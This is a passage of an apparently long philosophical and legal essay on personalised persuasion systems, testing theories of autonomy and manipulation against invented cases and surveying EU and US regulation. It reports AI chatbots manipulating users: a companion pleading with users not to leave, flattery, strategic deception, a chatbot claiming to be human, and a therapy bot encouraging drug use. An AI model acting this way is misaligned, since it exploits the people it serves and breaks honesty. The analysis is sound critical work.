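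People also stay with a service for reasons other than their profiles, such as friends, subscriptions and not wanting to learn a new app. To test fairly whether profiles keep people there, researchers could let a random half of users who are considering leaving transfer their full profile to a competitor, then compare how many in each half leave. If both halves left at the same rate, the profile would not be what was keeping them.

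## Whether such systems undermine autonomy or manipulate

An experiment can measure how much a message influenced someone, but not whether it wronged them. A message that gets someone to walk two hundred more steps a day may be welcome help, while one that leads to a single extra purchase may be an abuse. Philosophers mostly discuss this difference in terms of autonomy and manipulation. Autonomy means governing oneself by reasons and desires that one would accept as one's own on reflection. Manipulation is influence that is neither force nor open persuasion by reasons, though philosophers dispute what exactly makes influence manipulative.

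Three invented cases, all close to real products, help to compare the theories:

- A man installs an exercise app and asks it to push him. The app has learned that blunt messages at seven in the morning get him out of the door, so it sends those.
- A woman uses a shopping app that has learned when she gives in. She ignores offers by day but often buys after eleven at night, when she is tired, so the app holds its offers until then. Everything in them is true, including "only two left in your size".
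- A man talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. When he says goodbye, it begs him not to go and tells him that it needs him, and he usually stays a little longer.

The walker, the shopper and the companion's user could all do otherwise, so their freedom to act is mostly intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes this freedom from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move people are really their own. Someone can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy in one area, as an addicted smoker does with cigarettes. A few late-night purchases would not stop the shopper being an autonomous person, so the question is whether the purchases themselves are autonomous.

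### Desires that a person would stand by

Many theories of autonomy start from Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that craving. For Frankfurt, someone acts freely when the desire that moves her is the one she wants, without reservation, to be moved by. He was writing about freedom of the will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but other philosophers adopted his idea as a model of autonomy.

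The walker easily passes this test. At seven in the morning he wants both to stay in bed and to walk, but he wants to act on the desire to walk, and the app strengthens that desire.

Whether the app undermines the shopper's autonomy depends on what she thinks of her purchases. If she wakes up wishing she had resisted, the app has strengthened an impulse she opposes. But if she enjoys shopping late and would defend it, the app has only found a convenient time. The app's records look the same in both cases, so the company would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how often she returns things, whether she has tried to set herself a spending limit, or what she says when asked the next morning.

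This theory gives a clear reason to worry more about repeated adaptation than about a single nudge. Fruit placed in front of the cake is there for every customer, whatever state she arrives in. A system that learns from responses tries prompting people at many different moments and keeps the ones that lead to purchases. If someone buys most when she is least able to think about what she wants, the system will settle on those moments, even though nobody at the company looked for a weakness.

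Requiring approval may be too strict, however. People have habits and traits that are thoroughly their own but that they don't entirely approve of. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* argues that theories based on endorsement have trouble accounting for some such people. Her solution is to separate two forms of endorsement, both of which contribute to autonomy. Gerald Dworkin responded to similar objections by weakening the requirement, so that a person must be able to ask whether she identifies with a desire but need not answer yes. The shopper would then keep her autonomy as long as she can still ask that question, though an offer that expires at midnight leaves her little time to do so.

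A deeper difficulty is that approval can itself result from influence. If the app has spent a year telling the shopper that she deserves a treat, it may also have made her more relaxed about late-night spending. Checking that attitude against a still higher desire doesn't solve the problem, because the app may have shaped that desire too.

### Where the desires came from

John Christman and others therefore look at a person's history as well as her present attitudes. Christman (2020), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, stresses that a person's approval doesn't count if she formed it under conditions that effectively prevented her from reflecting. One way to apply this idea is to imagine showing people the system's log. The walker probably wouldn't mind learning that the app switched to blunt messages after he ignored gentle ones. But the shopper may well be furious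 to read that the app stopped sending daytime offers because she only buys when she is tired.

Months of adaptation can leave a much longer history to inspect than a single nudge does, and the endorsement test may miss that history entirely. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a viewer ends up fully endorsing a love of political comedy that the system produced by repetition. Under a historical theory, the way she acquired it can still be objectionable. Such systems could wrong people in this way, but nobody has yet shown that one has.

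Everyone's tastes have a history. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody would be autonomous if autonomy meant creating one's desires from nothing. Autonomy requires only that people can assess their desires critically. A historical theory of autonomy therefore has to explain which histories undermine it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Bernard Berofsky draws attention to inner states that undermine autonomy because they persist in a way that shields them from being tested by experience. Someone who learns to love jazz from her father's records will keep hearing other music, and may tire of jazz. If a feed gave her the same love and then stopped playing her anything else, she would not have that chance to tire of it. It seems objectionable to keep people away from experiences that might change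 their minds, whatever first influenced them. The same objection fits the exercise app that stopped sending morning messages, because without them the user had no chance to discover that she had changed, and the software had no way to detect it.

### Enough options, and the contented user

Joseph Raz's ideal of autonomy is that people should make their own lives, which takes more than having the right desires. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, summarise his conditions as competence, choices and independence. The choices have to be worth having. Raz gives the example of a man stuck in a pit who can decide when to eat and sleep, but little else. By the same reasoning, a screen showing ten crime dramas offers fewer than ten meaningful options.

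Unlike a single nudge, repeated adaptation can gradually remove options from view, as happened to some extent with Spotify's podcast shelf. But most people choose from far more options than one app displays. None of the three test cases leaves anyone with too few options to be autonomous, though the companion might come close if it took up so many evenings that the man stopped seeing his friends.

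These theories differ most over users who are happy. Suppose a woman has listened only to true crime for a year because her podcast app stopped suggesting anything else after the first week, and she is content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describe Frankfurt's later view, on which satisfaction with one's motives means an absence of "restlessness or resistance". She feels neither, so he would find nothing wrong. But an app that never plays her anything else also removes the occasions on which she might become restless. On a historical theory, her autonomy depends on whether she tried comedy and politics and returned to true crime, or never encountered them. Whether she meets Raz's condition depends on how much of her life the app covers. A narrow range of podcasts is a small loss, but it would be much more serious if the app narrowed the range of jobs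 she heard about.

Lock-in can therefore harm someone who doesn't mind it, but her contentment should carry some weight, and anyone who claims she has lost autonomy should have evidence. A good test would be to offer her a few unfamiliar programmes every week for a month. If she tries them and goes back to true crime, there is little reason to think the app has reduced her autonomy.

Some philosophers would also object to the exercise app, because they hold that an autonomous person must form plans free of other people's constraints, even constraints she chose. On this view, the walker became less autonomous by putting himself under a strict coach. The objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that such views reserve autonomy for ways of life the theorist finds acceptable. Such views would also imply that joining a rowing club with a demanding trainer makes a person less autonomous,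 which is a good reason not to apply them to the walker.

### Influence that stays hidden

Theories of manipulation concern the influence itself. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of persuasion by language models, follows them in describing manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions.

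The shopper's case fits this well. She sees the offers and knows that shops want to sell her things, but she doesn't know that the app has learned when she gives in, and she would struggle to find out. Susser's *Invisible Influence* imagines a cafeteria that rearranges its food for every person who walks in. Customers couldn't discover this by comparing where they saw the cake, because it would be in a different place for each of them.

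Habit also hides influence. Susser argues that people stop noticing the software they use every day, just as someone who is good with a hammer concentrates on the nail. He gives the example of Uber's map for drivers, which used to show exactly how much extra they would earn in busy areas, along with colours for rising demand. In October 2015 Uber removed the prices but kept the colours. Drivers who had learned to follow the colours could go on doing so without knowing what the trip would pay.

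An exercise app can disguise advertising as health advice. According to Susser, when Garmin's fitness app detected that a user had walked less than usual, it showed her a list of ten healthy habits, one of which was really an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. She had asked only for encouragement to walk.

The companion chatbot is harder to classify as manipulative if manipulation must be hidden, because its pleas are open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses cases of open influence to argue that manipulation need not be hidden. In one, taken from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see exactly what he is doing, but she cancels the trip out of guilt. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 keeps seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows how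 the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

The second example is much less convincing than the guilt trip, since the advertisements may only have raised a question that she had reason to consider. In the virtual-reality study, the chatbot's effect on opinions did not clearly drop after participants learned about the sensing, which gives some support to Klenk's view that awareness doesn't make people immune.

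Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on what the target knows. If the shopper reads an article and works out why her offers arrive at eleven, the view implies that the app no longer manipulates her, even though the company has changed nothing. The view also suggests that she could have prevented the manipulation by being more alert, and that governments should educate users instead of restraining companies. A supporter could instead define manipulation as an attempt at hidden influence. That would cover the shopper who finds out, but not the father, who hides nothing.

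### Getting around a person's reason

An older idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and the sort of subliminal advertising that probably never worked, but hardly anything that apps do. A looser definition, which counts any influence other than rational argument, is far too broad. It would include graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview, which are examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018).

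More recent accounts drop the idea that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators use a person's reasoning and interfere with it, so that she responds badly to the reasons she has. This describes the shopper better, because at eleven at night she still weighs the price of the boots against her bank balance, but less well than she would at noon. Robert Noggle's theory fits her better still. He holds that manipulation causes a person to make a mistake, such as acting against her own better judgement. If the shopper likes shopping late and so has no better judgement to act against, she makes no mistake and, on this theory, is not manipulated.

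In the companion example, the man's mistake is his guilt. Guilt is appropriate when leaving would hurt someone, so if the chatbot doesn't suffer when the conversation ends, he feels guilty about a harm that doesn't exist. He can feel this way without believing that the chatbot is a person, because people can feel a pull they know to be baseless. His case would be different if chatbots could suffer, though even then most people think badly of a friend who says "I need you" every time someone gets up to go home.

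A plea can also put pressure on people. Some philosophers place manipulation between persuasion and coercion, in cases where the target could refuse but would find it awkward. This fits the finding by De Freitas and colleagues that many people who stayed were polite.

Repeated adaptation matters to manipulation because people have different weaknesses. A guilt trip that works on one user can irritate another. A fixed message can exploit only weaknesses that many people share, but a system that learns from each user's responses can find that user's own weaknesses, or at least those of similar users.

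### Indifference to whether people see reasons

Klenk's own theory moves the test from the target to the influencer. Someone manipulates, on this view, when two things are true:

1. He aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to her any reasons she may have for it.

Roughly, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it had shown the target no reason. Klenk first called this carelessness, then renamed it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation* because people kept picturing someone lazy, and many manipulators plan carefully.

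The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason can serve as well as a good one. This closely describes a bandit algorithm, because its reward measures whether people responded, regardless of whether they learned something useful or felt guilty.

The theory therefore counts against the shopping app and the companion, but also against the exercise app, because its reward measures only steps. The designers can reduce the problem by restricting what the software may send. If the behavioural scientists who checked the Fitbit messages had also required each one to give an honest reason for walking, the software would still have been indifferent, but it could have chosen only from a carefully compiled set of messages.

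Klenk accepts that his definition is broad, because he doesn't use "manipulation" as a term of blame. Parents often steer small children without explaining, and he suspects that this is usually fine. On his definition, though, calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. The walker's app may be manipulative but unobjectionable, and any objection to the other two needs a further reason.

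### Whether software without intentions can manipulate

Unlike the father in Klenk's example, who wanted his daughter to stay at home, a bandit algorithm has no intentions. If manipulation requires an intention, the software seems unable to manipulate, and perhaps its makers didn't manipulate the shopper either, since none of them decided to approach her when she was tired.

Even between people, manipulation may require little intention. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes a woman who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant presents. She is plausibly manipulating them without ever consciously meaning to.

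The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers almost this exact case, an algorithm that tries out versions of an interface and keeps whichever increases some behaviour. It lists several possible conclusions. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the algorithm manipulates. One could also say that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who didn't take enough care to prevent it.

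Jones and Bergen suggest a way to sort the cases without settling what software can intend. They call deception strategic if it depends on rewards or instructions. This separates a model that makes random errors from one that misleads people only when that is rewarded more than telling the truth. The same test would work for pleading. If an AI companion begs only when a developer rewards it for longer conversations, the begging serves that reward, whether or not the model has any desire for company.

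In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) offers another way to avoid the question of whether software has a mind. He focuses on what it is to be manipulated, and argues that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it. Othello kills his wife because Iago has deceived him, and he would be just as manipulated if Iago were a robot. The same idea could help identify when contented users have been manipulated. Klenk builds on an argument that when oppressed people come to want only what they can get, injustice makes those wishes suspect. On this view, a listener who is happy with a narrow feed has no complaint if her tastes are narrow, but has been manipulated if she is happy because a company wrongly kept alternatives from her.

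That theory's usefulness depends on the account of injustice behind it. Klenk allows the injustice to be small, but someone still has to show that timing an offer for a tired customer violates one of her rights or entitlements.

Sætra and Mills sensibly count something as interference with liberty only when people are morally responsible for it. A fallen rock that blocks a path doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty, but a wall does, and so can negligence. Playing a causal part is not enough to make a person responsible. Sætra and Mills conclude that companies are responsible for algorithms they leave free to maximise some quantity.

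How to judge the companion chatbot depends largely on where its pleading came from, which De Freitas and colleagues couldn't determine. If a developer told the model to discourage people from leaving, the case is simple because a person intended it. If the pleading emerged from a reward for longer conversations, the developer may not have foreseen it in 2022, but that excuse is much weaker now, after published experiments and OpenAI's public trouble with flattery. If it came with a general model that the app's maker bought from another company, the two companies share responsibility, though no theory of manipulation can settle how much each bears. In all three cases, a company that has read the transcripts and leaves the pleading in place is choosing to keep it.

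### Objections from privacy and liberty

Sophie Gibert holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never merely because it is manipulation. The right to privacy is an obvious candidate.

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of privacy. Informational privacy is control over who knows things about you. Decisional privacy is protection from unwanted interference in your choices by people who have no right to interfere. What counts as interference depends on the relationship, so your partner may comment on how you raise your children but your boss may not. A feedback loop undermines both kinds of privacy, because the system collects information about one decision, uses it to interfere with the next, and then collects information about that decision too.

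This explains why the same message can be acceptable from one sender and not from another, which the theories of manipulation leave out. Advice to drink less may be welcome from a doctor, but not from a company that used someone's purchases to work out how much she drinks and has an insurance policy to sell, even if she remains free to ignore the advice. The walker invited his app to interfere with his mornings, so there is no violation until it passes his data to his employer or starts selling him vitamins. The shopper expects a shop to recommend boots, but not to know when her resistance is low.

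Companies reply that users consent and can always leave, but people can't consent to uses of their data that they have never heard of, and the uses change after they have clicked "agree". Leaving is also harder when an employer or insurer supplies the device. The argument against the practice has a more serious weakness, which is that it relies on what people reasonably expect. If every shop adopted the practice, customers would come to expect it, and the violation would seem to disappear. To prevent that, "what people reasonably expect" has to mean what companies ought to do, and the argument then needs a separate account of why companies ought not to adopt the practice.

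Liberty offers a different route. Yeung had argued that liberal political theory has little to say about such techniques once companies disclose them and users consent. Sætra and Mills disagree. They think that the traditional liberal idea of liberty, as the absence of interference by other people, can cover interference with the mind. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of influence | Are the intentions open? | Effect on what the person wants |
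|---|---|---|
| Coercive threat | Yes | Makes it irrelevant |
| Lies and deceit | No | Makes it irrelevant |
| Rational persuasion | Yes | Changes it, with her understanding |
| Subversion of the will | No | Changes it without her realising |

They compare rational persuasion to a path across an open field, a threat to barbed wire and a lie to a concealed trapdoor. They think liberals have neglected subversion of the will, such as when an app uses someone's known weaknesses to keep her online.

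They also hold that a user's contentment does not excuse subverting her will. People often identify with the wishes they end up with, but the objection is to the process, not the result. This view is stricter than Frankfurt's, and it is hard to apply to someone like the shopper. They define liberty as acting on a will that formed without interference attributable to other people, and after two years with a shopping app and thirty years of advertising before that, the shopper has no such will to return to. Their test works best when someone had a clear intention beforehand, like the companion's user, who had just said that he was going to bed.

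### What the theories conclude about the three cases

| Theory | Exercise app | Shopping app | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | No objection | Objection if she wishes she had resisted | Objection if he wishes he had left |
| History (Christman) | No objection | Objection if she would reject how the habit formed | The same test applies |
| Adequate options (Raz) | No objection | Little objection | Objection only if it displaces much of his life |
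| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Doubtful, since he can see the plea |
| Interference with reasoning (Renzo, Noggle) | Not manipulation if the messages are honest | Manipulation if it exploits a weakness | Manipulation |
| Indifference (Klenk) | Manipulation, probably harmless | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Privacy | No violation if the data stay put | Violation | Violation if it uses what he confides |
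| Liberty (Sætra and Mills) | No interference if he understands it | Interference | Interference if its purpose is hidden |

The shopping app is ordinary and makes no false claims, yet it attracts more objections than one might expect. Most people would find the companion's behaviour disturbing in a friend, but the hidden-influence theory does not easily explain why. This counts against the theory, at least as a definition of all manipulation.

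Much of the disagreement about the exercise app is over whether to use the word "manipulative". Klenk calls the app manipulative but doesn't object to it, while others avoid the word because they don't object. The disagreement about a shopper who is happy with her purchases is substantive. Frankfurt would not object, but Sætra and Mills would if the app had changed her will without her knowledge. I doubt any argument about the definition of manipulation could settle this, because they differ over how much weight to give a person's own satisfaction.

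### The case for personalised influence

Defenders of nudges often point out that something always shapes a choice. A cafeteria has to put some dish at eye level. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and patients are more likely to agree to it when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. Since influence is unavoidable, these defenders argue, there is nothing wrong with choosing it deliberately.

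One defence of influencing people's choices is that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which two rivals for a job are travelling to their interviews on a packed underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one candidate to bump the other out of the door just before it closes. The defence is even weaker for software that learns from its users. A cafeteria has to arrange its food somehow, but it doesn't have to study each customer, and a shopping app doesn't have to send a message at eleven at night. The defence does succeed against the view that autonomy means freedom from all influence.

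A better defence is that people want help keeping to their own goals, as the popularity of time limits in the study of digital addiction suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to support her autonomy. Sarah Buss goes further and doubts that manipulation threatens autonomy much, because its targets still make their own choices and people willingly accept a good deal of it in romance.

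Renzo replies that the friend is still imposing an end of his own on the woman, which is to see her reach her goal. This reply has some force in her case, because she never asked him to trick her. It has much less force against the exercise app, because the walker chose the goal, asked for the pressure and can withdraw the request whenever he likes.

His request does not cover every method, though. Suppose the app discovers that he walks furthest after messages that make him ashamed of his body. He asked the app to push him, and shame does push him, but he probably would not have agreed to this method if asked. A system that keeps trying new ways to raise its reward will eventually go beyond what the user had in mind. The natural remedy is for the app to ask for his consent again when its method changes.

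Many nudges also keep working after people learn about them. Defenders take this as a sign that nudges don't depend on trickery. Klenk draws the opposite conclusion. He finds the case of his marketing expert more troubling because knowing about the advertisements didn't protect her. Both could be right about different people, since some leave a default in place because they are happy with it and others because they can't resist. A study could tell these groups apart by disclosing the nudge, adding an easy way to switch it off, and recording who uses it.

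Disclosure usually tells people very little. As Sætra and Mills point out, someone who learns that an app uses nudges still doesn't know which of her biases it targets, who decided to use the nudges or how they chose them. It wouldn't help a shopper to read "We personalise your offers", but it might help her to read "We send you offers late at night because you seldom buy by day".

Finally, defenders can say that weak influence takes away little control. The small measured effects of tailoring support them, and make it absurd to say that these systems fully control their audience. Susser and Grimaldi (2021), in *Measuring Automated Influence*, accept that the evidence is mixed. They cite a study in which advertisements matched to people's psychological traits were nearly 50% more effective than generic ones, but fewer than 1% of viewers bought anything.

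But they also argue that many of the ethical objections don't depend on whether the influence works. A company that builds a profile of someone's weaknesses has invaded her privacy even if the profile is useless. For Klenk, a failed attempt at manipulation is still manipulative, though Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would say that it hasn't manipulated anyone. A weak average effect can also hide strong effects on a few people. Weak effects are therefore good evidence that these systems don't control people in general, but poor evidence about how they affect the shopper herself.

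### When good arguments wrong someone

All of this may suggest that there would be nothing wrong with a system that used only true statements and sound arguments. Whether that is true matters in practice, because the chatbots in the British experiments became more persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence.

Suppose the shopper asks the app's assistant whether to buy the boots. It gives her five good reasons, all true, and leaves out that the price will drop on Monday. Although it appealed to her reason throughout, it withheld the fact she would most have wanted to know. She might have agreed to hear a case for the boots, but not one she mistook for advice. The omission would wrong her even if the boots were the best choice, because she relied on the assistant to help her judge and it made the judgement for her. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of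 facts as their example of why there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation.

One-sided argument is often acceptable. Nobody expects a barrister to present the other side's case, and customers know that a salesman is trying to sell them something. Whether it is wrong depends on what role the listener believes the speaker has. This is a particular problem for chatbots, which can explain a tax form and recommend a product in the same helpful tone.

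Sætra and Mills also worry about persuasion between unequal parties. If a speaker knows a listener's personality and interests and can find the argument she is least able to answer, her freedom to reject it may be worth little. They compare this to a strong man blocking an office door, whom the person inside could in theory push past. They don't think the law could regulate such persuasion. A system can have a similar advantage without any information about the listener. If it has more facts available than any user and never tires, it can win arguments even when the user has the better case.

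## Design choices and laws that limit the loop

Designers and legislators can change parts of the feedback loop even if, as Sætra and Mills suspect, no law can stop a well-informed speaker from winning arguments. They can limit what the software observes, what earns a reward, which appeals it may use and how long it keeps a profile, and they can let users switch the software off. Most existing rules concern data and disclosure, and few mention the reward, although it largely determines what the software learns to do.

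### What the software may observe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's interests or behaviour, for example. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company then has to stop. The shopper whose app saves its offers for eleven at night could use this right, but only if she suspects what the app is doing. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, but the timing of a notification will rarely qualify.

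Regulators have enforced these rules, though slowly. In October 2024 Ireland's data protection authority fined LinkedIn €310 million over its use of members' data for behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, six years after the original complaint. In 2025 Italy's authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million, partly because it had no valid legal basis for processing users' data.

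*AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) points out that the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. It adds that chatbots have less need than social networks to infer things about their users. A social network might infer that someone who looks at dog pictures owns a dog, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses and secrets directly. A 2024 California law bars platforms from giving children feeds selected using information about them unless a parent agrees, and a federal appeals court let most of the law stand in September 2025.

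The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would extend some EU limits on advertising beyond online platforms. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), traders would not be allowed to use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, or to base the targeting on sensitive data such as health. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a wider ban that also covered personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The article on advertising leaves this out, so it would not protect an adult who is vulnerable only because they are tired.

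Limits on data probably protect privacy more than they reduce persuasion. In the British experiments, personal information made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. A shopping app can also use a customer's purchase times alone to detect that late offers sell.

### What earns a reward

A company could reward its software for what users endorse later, not for what they click. Suppose that 100 late-night offers lead to 8 purchases, and the next day customers are glad of 40% of them. The same number of midday offers leads to 5 purchases, and customers are glad of 90%. The two rewards favour different times:

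purchases per 100 offers: night 8, midday 5

endorsed purchases per 100 offers: night 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, midday 5 × 0.9 = 4.5

Few customers will answer a survey after every purchase, so the company would have to train a model to predict their answers. YouTube already does something similar: it surveys some viewers about videos they have watched and predicts what others would have said. But a predicted endorsement is still a proxy. When Meta trained a chatbot using a model that predicted heart reactions, the chatbot learned to say goodbye too often, and a model of next-day satisfaction could have its own flaws. People may also endorse a taste they acquired from the software, a problem that penalties on preference shifts are meant to address.

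The evidence for this approach is encouraging but indirect. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger, but the study didn't test the feed over weeks of use. Chai also kept more users by avoiding replies they might reject than by prolonging conversations, but users may stay with a chatbot they don't endorse. A direct test would randomly assign users to systems rewarded for either clicks or endorsement for several months, then compare returned purchases, regrets and cancelled accounts.

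American lawsuits put indirect pressure on companies to change the reward. Federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs sue over design features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a total of $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The sum is trivial for companies of this size, but they have reason to care about the result because they face thousands of similar claims. The verdict has limited bearing on learning from responses, because endless scrolling and autoplay can hold people's attention without personalisation.

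European regulators have acted against similar features. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a version of its app that gave users points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. It named endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised feed. A preliminary finding carries no fine.

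### Which appeals the software may use

The simplest safeguard is to limit the system to a set of approved messages, as in the Fitbit trial. A model that writes its own messages is much harder to supervise, especially since language models are poor at recognising exploitative replies. The law therefore has to describe forbidden kinds of influence in general terms.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

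- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It applies only if the system also materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

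Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the word "purposefully" in the Act does not exempt software that discovers manipulation by trial and error. The Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without its maker intending them. It also tells authorities to consider how severe, lasting and reversible a harm is, and the Act's recitals state that harm can accumulate.

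Even so, an ordinary loop that maximises clicks will seldom reach the threshold. If late offers lead the shopper to spend an extra €30 a month, she loses €360 a year. This could be significant if she is behind on her rent, but for most customers it is not. It would also be hard to show that an offer caused her to buy the boots, because the company's experiments measure extra purchases across a group and don't identify who made them.

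If a companion chatbot delays a user by 80 seconds at each of three goodbyes a day, the delays add up to about 24 hours a year. That probably isn't significant harm unless he loses sleep, work or friendships as a result. Clicks and messages don't record these losses, so an authority would need evidence about users' lives that the company may never have collected.

| Case | Is significant harm likely? |
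|---|---|
| Exercise app with honest prompts | No |
| Shopping app that waits until a customer is tired | Only if the spending causes serious hardship |
| Companion that pleads with users to stay | Only if the lost time has serious consequences |
| Therapy chatbot that encourages gullible users to take drugs | Yes |

The last case comes from the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and a real service that behaved this way would be a strong candidate for the ban. The customer service experiment is less clear-cut. Some models steered people who were short of money from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher, and losing $270 could be significant harm to someone who can't pay for food. The second ban might also apply if the person is poor, but not if they are merely tired.

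Consumer law fits the ordinary loop better because it doesn't require significant harm. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban traders from running online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of false claims that a product is almost sold out, which a model rewarded for clicks might invent. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would count as an economic decision. The companion's pleas could therefore break the law even if the user never pays.

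Sibony and colleagues describe this as a clarification of how EU law already applies, so authorities may not need the new Act to bring such a case. But the Act would make enforcement easier. National authorities currently enforce the rules on unfair commercial practices. Under the Act, the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog stresses that this is only a proposal. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

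The Digital Services Act already bans deceptive design on online platforms. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a blue tick that misled people about which accounts X had verified. An inspector can see a fixed feature like the tick on the screen, but an offer timed to reach each customer at her weakest moment is much harder to find. Belli makes a similar point about chatbots, whose conversations only the user and the company can see. He also objects that the AI Act relies mainly on companies' assessments of their own systems.

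### Sparing useful health prompts

A broad ban could also prohibit prompts that people want. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that many people seek persuasion when they sign up for weight management or coaching. The AI Act's recitals partly address this by excluding lawful medical treatment and ordinary lawful advertising from the ban. The guidelines' example of what the ban could cover is a wellbeing chatbot that pushes vulnerable users to exercise excessively without rest or water.

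Banning all rewards for engagement would be more damaging, because the ban would also cover the app for people trying to eat less salt, which earns a reward when someone opens it near a grocery shop. A better rule would depend on whether the reward stands in for a goal the user chose, whether the messages are honest and whether the user can easily stop them. Companies would still dispute what users had chosen, but the salt app could pass and the late-night shopping app probably could not.

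Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, proposes a more fundamental protection, a right to mental self-determination. He argues that existing rights protect people's freedom to hold and express thoughts but not the process of forming them. He adopts the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, so an honest exercise app would usually not count as manipulative, though its maker might have to explain why it sends blunt messages at seven in the morning.

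### What companion chatbots must disclose

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must say clearly that its chatbot is software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

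An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging increased engagement. This provision would have come closest to regulating the loop, but legislators removed it. The final law therefore allows a chatbot to urge a teenager not to leave an hour after reminding him that it is software.

Disclosure can also fail inside the conversation. For *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while Pi said that it was an AI. Nastia may not have broken California's law, because a notice elsewhere on the screen might satisfy it, but a notice is much less effective if the character contradicts it.

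Other action has led to settlements and policy changes more often than rulings. Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of them, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbot's design had caused the deaths. The company had already stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations in 2025 (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, asked seven companies how they make money from engagement with their chatbots. Their answers could help show whether longer conversations are rewarded, but the inquiry itself imposes no limits.

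### How long a profile lasts

A reset button can correct an estimate that the software has stopped testing. In the reminder trial, authority messages began with an estimated success rate of 0.52. After five failures, the estimate would be 0.12. A reset would return it to 0.52, so the software would try authority messages again. However, the user has to realise something is wrong before she has a reason to press the button.

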